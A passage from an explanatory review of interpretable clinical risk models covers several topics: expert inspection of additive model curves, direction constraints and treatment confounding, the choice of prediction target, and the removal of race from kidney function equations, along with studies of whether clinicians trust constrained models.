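A study at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany, is a better test of inspection because the team recorded what it found in every part of a model. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) used 15,589 intensive care stays between 2006 and 2019 to predict whether a patient discharged to an ordinary ward would return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days. This happened after 5.7% of stays.

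The researchers started with 1,423 features, far too many to inspect. An automatic procedure reduced the model to 80 curves for single features and five terms for pairs of features, together called risk functions. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85. One physician worked in the intensive care units, and the other was responsible for the department's data systems. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per function.

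Before starting, the three agreed on four kinds of problem to look for, and a function could have more than one:

| Problem | Functions flagged | Functions removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the data were collected | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Too hard to interpret | 17 | 10 |

Altogether they flagged 33 functions, removed 18 and kept the other 15 despite their problems.

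The clearest success involved partial thromboplastin time, a blood test that measures how long blood takes to clot. One curve gave a lower risk to patients whose highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. While looking at the distribution of the results, the team noticed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The pattern came from the old procedure for heart surgery patients, so it would have been wrong for future patients. The team removed all five functions based on this test. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, no one had raised this problem before the inspection. One of the inspectors ran the data systems, which probably helped.

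The team removed all five pair terms, the most important terms in the model, because they could not interpret them. One combined age with how much a measure of blood acidity had varied over three days. The physicians could read the grid for this term but couldn't work out what it meant for a patient, since doctors don't normally think about those two things together. Pair terms may therefore be readable in a technical sense but impossible for clinicians to check.

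Hegselmann and colleagues report that the inspection improved performance, but their own figures suggest a different explanation:

| Model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Additive, 80 single-feature curves | 0.681 |
| Additive, with five pair terms added | 0.646 |
| Additive, after inspection (67 curves) | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, 1,423 features | 0.665 |
| SAPS II, an existing severity score | 0.607 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.594 |
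| Logistic regression, 130 features | 0.587 |

Adding the pair terms had lowered the model's AUC, and removing them restored it. Removing 13 single-feature curves as well made almost no difference, so the physicians' judgement about those curves hardly affected how well the model ranked patients. The gap between the inspected model and the boosted trees is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On data from an American hospital, after the researchers had retrained both models, the boosted trees had a slightly higher AUC, 0.772 against 0.760.

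None of these models is very good. If a hospital set the inspected model to identify half of the patients who would return or die, only about one in nine flagged patients would return or die.

The study can't show what share of the dangerous patterns the team found, because nobody knew in advance how many there were. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in a model before asking clinicians to inspect it. The team's comments suggest that some dangerous patterns would stay in the model. Most functions had at least a partial problem, so the team removed only those with a clear problem that affected many patients. Such a rule tends to leave in patterns that are dangerous for a small group. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would often make different choices, although they did not test this.

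### Plausible explanations

The inspectors in Münster also noticed that they tended to explain curves without clear evidence, and to trust that the algorithm had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret. Both habits make an inspection less reliable. A doctor can think of a reason for almost any bump in a curve, and having a reason makes the bump look like medical knowledge. The final model's age curve still has a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

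Treatment records offer one way to test an explanation. Lengerich and colleagues studied three sets of intensive care records that cover about three decades at one hospital. In all three, the risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above the healthy range, but starts to fall at 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the most recent records, patients receive more water and electrolyte replacement once their sodium reaches about the level where the risk starts to fall. This doesn't prove that treatment causes the fall, but it is much better evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

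Lengerich and colleagues have also automated part of the search. One test looks for sudden jumps by checking whether a curve with a jump fits the outcomes better than one with a straight line in its place. The other looks for points where a rising curve starts to fall, or the reverse. These tests could direct doctors to the suspicious parts of a model with thousands of curves. But neither test works on a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, because two values don't form a curve, so someone still has to know that asthma should not lower the risk.

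### Equally accurate models with different curves

Doctors usually inspect one model, although another fitting method could have produced a different one from the same records. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. The four best methods had almost the same average AUC, and on the pneumonia data three of them scored between 0.852 and 0.853. But equally accurate models often had very different curves.

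In one set of intensive care records, some patients had no measurement of how well oxygen passes from their lungs into their blood. These patients were mostly healthier, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the average value, 332. Two methods produced a curve with a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would make a careful reader suspicious. A third method, which draws smooth curves called splines, could not reproduce the drop. It spread the effect over values from 300 to 600 and so underestimated the risk of patients who really had those values. A doctor looking at this smooth, believable curve would have little reason to object.

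Jagged curves can mislead as well. The explainable boosting machine, a tree-based program, showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so treatment may not fully explain the dips in the real data.

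Sparsity can hide a pattern. Chang and colleagues compared the standard boosting machine, which spreads effects over many features, with a version that concentrates them on a few. On records of criminal defendants, the two predicted reoffending about equally accurately, but the sparse version showed almost no effect of race while the standard one showed a clear effect. The sparse model may still have been unfair, because correlated features could carry the same information. In a clinical model, the misleading effect of asthma could likewise end up in a feature such as wheezing. In the Münster study, Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic selection may have removed features that the physicians needed to see to recognise a problem.

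### What an edit leaves behind

Because a model divides credit among correlated features arbitrarily, it is hard to know whether an edit has worked. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that the same is true of whole curves. Suppose some function h₁ of one feature nearly always equals some function h₂ of another. Then, for any number Δ,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δh₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δh₂(x₂)].

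Suppose almost every patient with asthma has an inhaler prescription and almost nobody else does. Suppose also that the asthma and inhaler terms together lower the log-odds of death by 0.22, which makes the odds 20% lower. The model could divide this effect between the two terms in different ways and make nearly the same predictions before any edit. If the whole effect is in the asthma term, deleting that term removes it. If asthma contributes −0.07 and the inhaler −0.15, deleting the asthma term still leaves asthmatic patients with odds 14% lower than they would otherwise be. If asthma contributes +0.10 and the inhaler −0.32, an inspector who checked only the asthma term would conclude that the model was sound.

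A constraint set before training doesn't avoid the problem. In Garve's online discussion *Monotone models*, a user of the explainable boosting machine asked its developers to add monotonic constraints. Caruana replied that training tends to compensate for such a constraint by using correlated features. Garve had shown that the program divides a feature's effect equally between two exact copies, so two identical asthma columns would each contribute −0.11. Deleting one column's term after training would remove half of the effect, but constraining that column during training so that it can't lower the predicted risk would remove none, because the other column would take on the full −0.22.

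This is why InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the manual page for the program, generally recommends making a curve monotonic after training. But it warns that this edit leaves any pair terms unchanged. If a model includes a pair term for age and cancer, levelling the age curve after 100 doesn't guarantee that predicted risk stays level for a cancer patient. To guarantee this, the builder has to exclude pair terms that contain age.

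Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several equally good models instead of one. This would help them notice when an effect moves from one feature to another, but it would also take longer, and inspecting a single model took four hours in Münster. A quicker check after an edit is to compare the predictions for asthmatic patients with those for otherwise similar patients, with all the terms added together. Wang and colleagues set the asthma term in the pneumonia model to zero but did not report how much of the effect remained in the other terms.

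## Which should win when the data and medical knowledge disagree?

The pneumonia model was fairly easy to correct, because researchers could explain why asthma looked protective. The bladder cancer study *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* is a harder case. Its patients with more advanced tumours had fewer recurrences, and nobody has established why. The researchers constrained the model to match medical knowledge. Whether that was right depends on what caused the pattern and on what doctors would use the predictions for.

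### The direction test

The data come from BOXIT, a British trial in people whose bladder cancer had not grown into the muscle of the bladder wall. Surgeons can remove such tumours, but they often come back. The trial enrolled 472 patients at 51 sites between 2007 and 2012. Clinicians examined the patients' bladders on a fixed schedule, so the trial probably missed fewer recurrences than ordinary hospital records would. The researchers excluded 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435 patients, 153 (35.2%) had a recurrence.

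The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 18 predictors, with and without constraints on seven of them. They repeated this on 50 splits of the data and ran a direction test each time. For every patient, the test moves one feature to the next-worse value that occurs in the data, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether predicted risk falls. For example, it changes a tumour from stage Ta, confined to the bladder's lining, to T1, which has grown into the tissue beneath. If the predicted risk then drops from 40% to 31%, that counts as a violation.

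| Feature made worse | How often the unconstrained model's predicted risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The constrained model had no violations, as XGBoost guarantees. Logistic regression had the same fault as the unconstrained model. Its coefficient was negative for carcinoma in situ in all 50 runs, for grade in 47 and for stage in 41.

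The usual checks did not reveal the reversed effects. The average AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unconstrained model predicted somewhat too many recurrences, but a standard recalibration corrected this without removing the reversed effects. A SHAP importance plot ranks features by the average size of their contributions, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was in the top ten.

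The researchers' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that SHAP did not reveal the problem. They calculated that the correlation between a patient's stage and the SHAP contribution of stage was −0.85 without constraints and +0.88 with them, so anyone who had looked at the sign of the contributions for stage would have seen the reversal. The direction test is still the better check because it tests the model's predictions directly. The researchers estimate that the test takes an afternoon.

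### Noise or a real pattern

The test shows that a model and a rule disagree, but not which of them is wrong. For the number of tumours, it is probably the model. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences in this trial, as doctors expect, yet the unconstrained model reversed the effect in about a fifth of the tests. The true effect might conceivably differ once all the other features are fixed, but noise is a simpler explanation. A standard sample-size formula requires 1,454 patients for a model with 18 predictors, and this one had 435. Medical knowledge should win here because the constraint removes errors that the data never supported.

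Stage is different, because in these data a higher stage goes with fewer recurrences, the opposite of what medical knowledge predicts. The cancer came back in 45.1% of the 204 patients with stage Ta, 28.4% of the 183 with T1 and 18.8% of the 48 with Tis, the stage given to carcinoma in situ. Among patients without carcinoma in situ, the rates were 47.4% for Ta and 28.3% for T1, a gap far too large to be due to chance. T1 patients also had fewer recurrences than Ta patients in PHOTO, another British trial. More records of the same kind would only give an unconstrained model stronger evidence that a higher stage means a lower risk of recurrence.

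### What the constraint did

A rule that contradicts the data this strongly can force a model to give every patient the same prediction. Suppose a model uses only stage, and its predicted risk may never fall as stage rises. The best fit averages neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. T1 and Tis together had 61 recurrences among 231 patients, or 26.4%. That is still below the 45.1% for Ta, so all three groups have to share one prediction, 153/435 = 35.2%.

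| Stage | Patients | Observed recurrence | Best non-decreasing fit | Error in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ta | 204 | 45.1% | 35.2% | 10 too low |
| T1 | 183 | 28.4% | 35.2% | 7 too high |
| Tis | 48 | 18.8% | 35.2% | 16 too high |

This is only an illustration. The study's own model can use its 17 other predictors to make up for some of these errors. But its constraints had a similar effect on stage. In the constrained model, stage typically ranked 17th of the 18 predictors in importance, carcinoma in situ 18th and grade 15th. The researchers write that the constraint "does not reorient these three features; it silences them". The constrained model therefore makes almost no use of how advanced the cancer is, rather than learning that worse cancer means higher risk.

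The AUC stayed level because the model could rank patients equally well with its other predictors, mainly the eleven without constraints. One of those may be correlated with the removed feature and carry the same pattern. The researchers removed the number of treatment doses but kept whether a patient had any induction treatment, the first course of drugs after surgery. Doctors may have given this treatment mostly to patients with advanced disease.

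The researchers argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect. If treatment made advanced cancer look protective, they say, that reversed effect would disappear in a clinic that treats patients differently. This is reasonable if their explanation is right. They tested both versions on sites left out of training, where a safer model might be expected to do better, and both had an AUC of 0.721. But all the sites belonged to one trial, so treatment may not have varied enough for the advantage to appear.

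### Why severe disease can look protective

The researchers favor treatment confounding as the explanation, the distortion that arises when sicker patients receive more intensive treatment. In an invented example, 100 patients have early disease and 100 have advanced disease. Without intensive treatment, the cancer would return in 40 of the early group and 60 of the advanced group. The treatment halves the risk, and doctors give it to everyone with advanced disease and nobody else. The records would then contain 40 recurrences in the early group and 30 in the advanced group.

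| | Early disease | Advanced disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without intensive treatment | 40% | 60% |
| Risk under usual care | 40% | 30% |
| Prediction of a model that may not lower risk for advanced disease | 35% | 35% |

An unconstrained model would correctly learn the risks under usual care. A doctor who withheld treatment because of its 30% estimate for advanced disease would double the patient's risk. The constrained model no longer ranks advanced disease as safer, but its 35% estimate is neither the risk under usual care nor the risk without treatment. For a patient with advanced disease who is deciding whether to accept treatment, that estimate is 25 points below the risk of going without it. A direction rule can stop a model from ranking advanced disease as safer, but it contains no information about how large the risk would be without treatment.

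The researchers could not confirm that treatment caused the pattern in the bladder study, because BOXIT had no measure of treatment intensity that was sufficiently independent of how advanced the disease was. They also cite an earlier finding that allows another explanation. Among patients on long-term BCG, an immune treatment put into the bladder, the number of tumours and the rate of earlier recurrences predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. Doctors may therefore be right that a higher stage is worse, but wrong to expect it to cause more recurrences in patients treated this way. If so, the constraint would apply knowledge about progression and death to recurrence.

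A feature can also appear protective because the model includes its consequences. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) discuss a model of death from covid-19 that used the records of more than 17 million British adults. With everything else in the model fixed, current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. But the model included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so comparing people with the same lung health leaves out much of smoking's harm. A non-smoker with lung disease is also more likely than a smoker with lung disease to have some other weakness, perhaps a genetic one, that makes covid-19 more dangerous. Policymakers initially took the result to mean that smoking protects people, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

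This is a problem when clinicians choose the directions of the constraints. A doctor who says that smoking raises the risk of death is probably thinking of all of smoking's effects, including lung disease, but the constraint applies with lung disease held fixed. The doctor's belief can therefore be correct and still be the wrong rule for that model.

### Which risk should the model estimate?

An insurer and a doctor can need different numbers for the same patient. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, slides for a 2022 talk, Caruana calls the unedited pneumonia model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment decisions on it. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die given the care they will actually get, so the low predicted risk is right. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know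 the risk at home. For forecasting outcomes under unchanged care, the data should win, because raising the predicted risk for asthma would make the forecast worse.

A model's target of prediction is the exact risk it is meant to estimate. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines four possible targets for patients who may start a treatment after the prediction. It illustrates them with data from 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. In the table, T is the time until death, V is the time until a transplant, and X is what doctors know about the patient at the start. The estimates are for a 50-year-old who begins haemodialysis, the kind of dialysis that filters the blood through a machine.

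| Target | Definition | Ten-year estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death under usual care, with or without a transplant | P(T ≤ 10 years, given X) | 43% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | P(the earlier of T and V ≤ 10 years, given X) | 95% |
| Death before any transplant | P(T ≤ 10 years and T < V, given X) | 34% |
| Death if nobody received transplants | P(T without transplants ≤ 10 years, given X) | 59–62% |

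All four estimates come from the same patients and use only age and type of dialysis. A doctor who mistook 43% for the risk without a transplant would greatly underestimate the benefit of a transplant. A rule that risk must rise with age would not help, because the builder still couldn't tell from it which of these numbers the model is producing. Published models are often unclear about this too. A review found 16 models that predicted the time until death on dialysis. For five of them, the papers didn't describe how transplants were handled. Another five in effect estimated the risk without transplants, but their papers didn't explain this.

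Predicting risk under usual care is sensible for planning beds or budgets, but treatment decisions require the risk under each option. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that offering treatment to people with a high predicted risk assumes that the prediction is their risk without treatment. Standard models rarely estimate that risk, and *The risks of risk assessment* describes how three common ways of handling treatment all fail to estimate it.

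Some prediction models include treatment as a predictor. A New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, based on more than 400,000 people, includes blood pressure drugs. For one woman who smokes and takes these drugs, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no drugs" lowers the prediction to 8%, but stopping the drugs would not protect her. People who take them have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model doesn't include that history.

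Other model builders use only patients who had the same treatment, which leaves the comparison just as unequal. A review of 58 studies on life support with a heart-lung machine found that all of them used only patients who received it, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

The remaining option is to ignore treatment. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for people in its data who started statins later. A person may have a low predicted risk partly because similar people went on to take the drug.

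### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Using a model changes treatment, and this can make a harmful model look better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

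With some invented numbers, suppose there are 500 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 100 deaths, and the AUC rises because the patients whom the model ranked as likely to die now die more often. Checking the model against medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem either. Doctors expect faster growth to mean shorter survival, and the model predicts the same, so it would pass every direction test. The mistake is to treat a prediction of who will die as a prediction of who will benefit.

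Calibration does change in this example, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But monitoring calibration is not a reliable safeguard, because calibration also changes when using a model helps patients. If a model predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack and the doctor responds with a drug that halves that risk, the prediction will look twice as high as it should be.

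Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it cannot have improved treatment decisions. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or the treatment had no effect on the patients whose treatment decision changed. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Even so, it undermines the common practice of judging a model in use by whether it stays accurate. To find out whether patients do better, they recommend a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get access to the model.

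### Estimating the risk without treatment

A randomised trial is the most direct source for untreated risk because treatment is assigned by chance, which makes the untreated group comparable with the treated one. But trials tend to be small and exclude many kinds of patient, so researchers usually have to use ordinary medical records and correct for how doctors chose treatments.

One method stops following each patient when treatment starts and gives more weight to similar patients who are still untreated. If only one in five patients with a certain history remains untreated, that patient counts five times, to represent all five. A related method, the marginal structural model, keeps treated patients in the analysis and uses weights to estimate how the treatment affected them.

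These methods depend on strong assumptions, which *Prediction meets causal inference* sets out. The records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, including test results that changed over time. They must also include untreated patients of every relevant kind. If a hospital sends all its asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care, no method can estimate from its records what would happen to them at home. Finally, the estimate of risk without treatment assumes that patients wouldn't live differently if they knew no treatment was available.

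Another approach takes the effect of treatment from trials and fixes it in the model. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the records of 4 million people in the UK. Its example is Jane, a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 17.7% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.3% if she doesn't. With the drug effect fixed from trials, the estimates are 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without.

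Using the trial value is also a structural constraint, but it is much more informative than a direction rule because it specifies how much the drugs help. A rule that the drugs may never raise predicted risk would probably have set their effect to about zero, and Jane would have concluded that her tablets make no difference.

But fixing one number can create new errors. Suppose Jane takes the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. Her predicted risk with the drugs is now 11.1%, although it was 12.8% at the first visit. The new prediction includes the benefit twice, once through the drugs themselves and once through the lower blood pressure they produced. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment. Her predicted risk is then 13.0% with the drugs and 17.5% without them at both visits.

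Most of their accuracy checks assume that the imported trial effects are correct. In a further check, they tried to estimate the treatment effects from millions of records by weighting patients, and the effects came out in the opposite direction from those in the trials. They suspect that the records lack some of the reasons doctors prescribed the drugs. If the purpose is to choose a treatment, good trial evidence should override an association in the records. A majority vote among five clinicians, like the one behind the prostate cancer constraints, doesn't deserve the same authority.

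### When the medical knowledge is wrong

Kidney medicine has a well-documented example of experts agreeing on something false. Doctors seldom measure directly how fast the kidneys filter blood. They estimate it with equations based on creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of these equations. The first widely used one, from 1999, raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients. Its developers justified this by claiming that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Obayemi and colleagues call this a misconception unsupported by evidence.

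An equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159 instead. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. For a Black patient whose estimate without the multiplier is 18, the equation gives 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, just above the threshold, so the patient can't start collecting time until their kidneys get worse. The same happens to every Black patient whose estimate without the multiplier is between 17.3 and 20. A white patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level would already be collecting time.

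The multiplier came from data, not from doctors overriding the data. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026) that it was based on studies in which people who identified as Black had higher creatinine levels. The medical explanation was mistaken because it treated a difference between groups of study participants as a fact about Black bodies. That explanation gave doctors a reason to accept the pattern, much as the inspectors in Münster found reasons for bumps in their curves.

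Because the belief and the data agreed, the usual safeguards would not have caught the mistake. A panel of kidney specialists in 2009 might well have approved the direction, and the equation would then have passed a direction test. In the prostate cancer study, reversing the clinicians' directions made the model less accurate, but a mistaken explanation that fits the data doesn't lower accuracy, so there is no such warning. Scholars in medicine and the social sciences eventually exposed the problem by asking why an equation about kidneys should contain a social category at all, and how it affected the patients in that category.

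Some specialists feared that removing the multiplier would make kidney disease look more severe than it was, MDedge reports, and the kidney researcher Levey and coauthors argued in 2020 for a cautious approach that kept the estimates accurate. In 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race. Researchers refitted the equation without race rather than simply deleting the multiplier. Transplant centres had to use the new equation from July 2022. From January 2023, they also had to restore lost waiting time to Black patients already on their lists.

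### What happened after the race term was removed

Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 kidney transplant candidates across the United States (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 Black candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy change and then levelled off. This makes sense if the policy mostly cleared a backlog of people who had already waited long enough.

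UNOS, which runs the waiting list, reports similar changes (UNOS, 2024). The share of kidney transplants going to Black recipients rose by 1.8 percentage points, and a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of listing rose by 3.2 points. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group, so the fall among Black candidates can't be credited to the policy. None of these comparisons is randomised, but the rise in transplants is easier to attribute to the policy than most changes of this kind, because waiting time directly affects who gets the next kidney.

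Many patients who might have benefited received no extra time. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients identified through the national list as candidates. Only 109 received extra time, an average of 2.7 years each. For 104 others, the centre couldn't find old laboratory results showing that they would have crossed the threshold earlier. Nine had died and 26 had left the list before anyone assessed them. A corrected equation applies to new patients at once, but undoing the old equation's effects depends on records that may be scattered among clinics or lost.

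Removing the multiplier may also harm some Black patients, because doctors reduce the dose of many drugs, or withhold them, when the same estimate of kidney function is low. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*, a 2025 review, describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early cancer trials. Across ten drugs, removing the multiplier increased the number of patients who would have been ineligible for a drug or received a lower dose by 61% to 163%. Some of these patients would get too little chemotherapy if the new estimates are too low, but if the new estimates are right, the old equation had been exposing them to doses that were too high.

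The effect on other drugs may be small. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, a 2025 study of 300 Black patients, found that the new equation made little difference to who could take diabetes drugs or at what dose. In June 2026, leading American pharmacy organisations urged a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions (National Kidney Foundation, 2026).

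An estimate of kidney function that is slightly too low brings a patient closer to a transplant but further from a full dose of chemotherapy, so no fixed adjustment is safer for both decisions, whereas a more accurate measurement helps with both. Cystatin C, like creatinine, is a substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys work. A 2012 equation that combined the two adjusted estimates for Black patients by 8%, compared with 16% for creatinine alone. Race had apparently been a proxy for something that a second blood test could partly measure. Even Levey and coauthors, who wanted to move slowly, proposed wider use of cystatin C in 2020.

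## Do constraints change how clinicians trust and use a model?

Few researchers have shown clinicians similar models with and without direction constraints to test which they accept more readily. Doctors seem likely to favor the constrained model because it agrees with what they already believe, though this may not always happen. The kidney equation shows that a model can agree with doctors' beliefs and still be wrong.

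### Rules for spotting dementia

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) reported an early test in dementia screening in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*. They trained a program to write short if–then rules that sorted patients into normal and mildly impaired, using the records of patients who had answered two standard sets of questions about memory, attention and orientation. Without constraints, the program often treated wrong answers as signs of health. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street. With constraints, the program could use a mistake only as evidence of impairment, and had to treat greater age as a sign of impairment and more education as a sign of health.

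The researchers produced 16 rule lists of each kind and printed each on a separate sheet. Two neurologists read the sheets in random order and rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions that point the wrong way | 2.13 | 0 |
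| Average rating, neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Average rating, neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both kinds of list were short, readable and equally accurate, so the constraints are the most likely reason for the higher ratings. The ratings also correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way conditions (0.43 and 0.62 for the two neurologists) than with the total number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules, but Neurologist 2, who had no connection with it, showed the same preference.

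But an average of 2.38 out of 10 is still low. One reason may be that one of the constrained lists classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they answer the questions. This rule satisfies every constraint, since education counts in the right direction, but few neurologists would want to screen patients that way.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle published a larger version of the study in 2001, adding a second dataset about the risk of intellectual disability. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* reports that experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. Both studies measured only whether experts said they would use the rules, not whether they used them with patients. In the 1997 study, experts were more willing to use the constrained rules even though those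 rules were no more accurate. A neurologist could still have good reason to prefer them, for example because a wrong-way rule might fail at another clinic, but the researchers did not test that.

### Six clinicians and 216 patients

Vallon and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their prostate cancer models, but these were black boxes, so the clinicians had to judge them through post hoc explanations. Six clinicians assessed 36 patients each. For every patient, they saw two charts of SHAP contributions, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained one, without knowing how the models differed. Each chart showed the five most important features and whether each raised or lowered predicted survival. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction.

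The clinicians chose the constrained model for 103 of the 216 patients (47.7%, 95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they had no overall preference. They also weren't very sure of their choices. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 2.62 when they chose the constrained model and 2.65 when they chose the other.

These figures appear only in the paper's appendix. Vallon and colleagues give a more favourable impression in the abstract, where they report that the more the two models differed for a patient, the more apparent the difference was in clinical interpretation. This result comes from the same 216 choices as the average in the appendix, but it describes how the choices varied with the distance between the models. The researchers calculated that distance for each patient by adding up the differences between the models' SHAP contributions, then used logistic regression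 to test whether it predicted the clinicians' choices. The coefficient was 0.2947 (p = 0.031), so each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by e^0.2947, or about 1.34.

A slope can be positive even if the average is below half. If clinicians choose the constrained model 47.7% of the time at the average distance of about 5.1, and we ignore the differences between the nine pairs of models in the experiment, the coefficient implies that they choose it about 62% of the time at a distance of 7.1 but only 34% of the time at 3.1. If clinicians simply couldn't tell similar models apart, the 34% should be close to 50%. Either they preferred the unconstrained model when the two were similar, for which there is no obvious reason, or the slope is partly due to chance. Chance is quite plausible with six clinicians, especially as the regression adjusted for the pair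 of models but not for the clinician.

The experiment also gave the clinicians an unusually good chance to notice a difference. The researchers used only pairs of models that differed more than most, and they picked half of the patients from those for whom the two models' predictions differed most.

The neurologists probably showed a clearer preference because they could read the rules and see what was wrong. A rule that treats not knowing the date as a sign of health is obviously absurd. A chart for one prostate cancer patient shows the prediction only at his actual stage, so clinicians can't see from it that the model would predict better survival if his stage were worse. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may not fully capture how the models differ. A constraint inside a black box can therefore improve the model's behaviour without clinicians noticing, and then it can't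 increase their trust.

### A visible formula and a hidden one

Even a clinician who prefers a model may use it badly. People often claim that a readable model helps its users rely on it appropriately, because they can see when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this claim in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. The model was readable, but the participants were lay people recruited online, and they estimated the prices of New York apartments.

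Participants made their estimates with help from a linear formula that used either two or eight features. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Hiding the coefficients did not change the predictions, so any effect on people's estimates came from the display.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in its predictions (0.25 points on a five-point scale). On average, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

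The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A direction constraint would not have helped, since it is reasonable for the price to rise with the number of bathrooms. The formula was wrong because it added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

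Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. Two later results support this. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's errors as well as the others did. In the fourth, the visible formula did significant harm among participants who got no message, but not among those who saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

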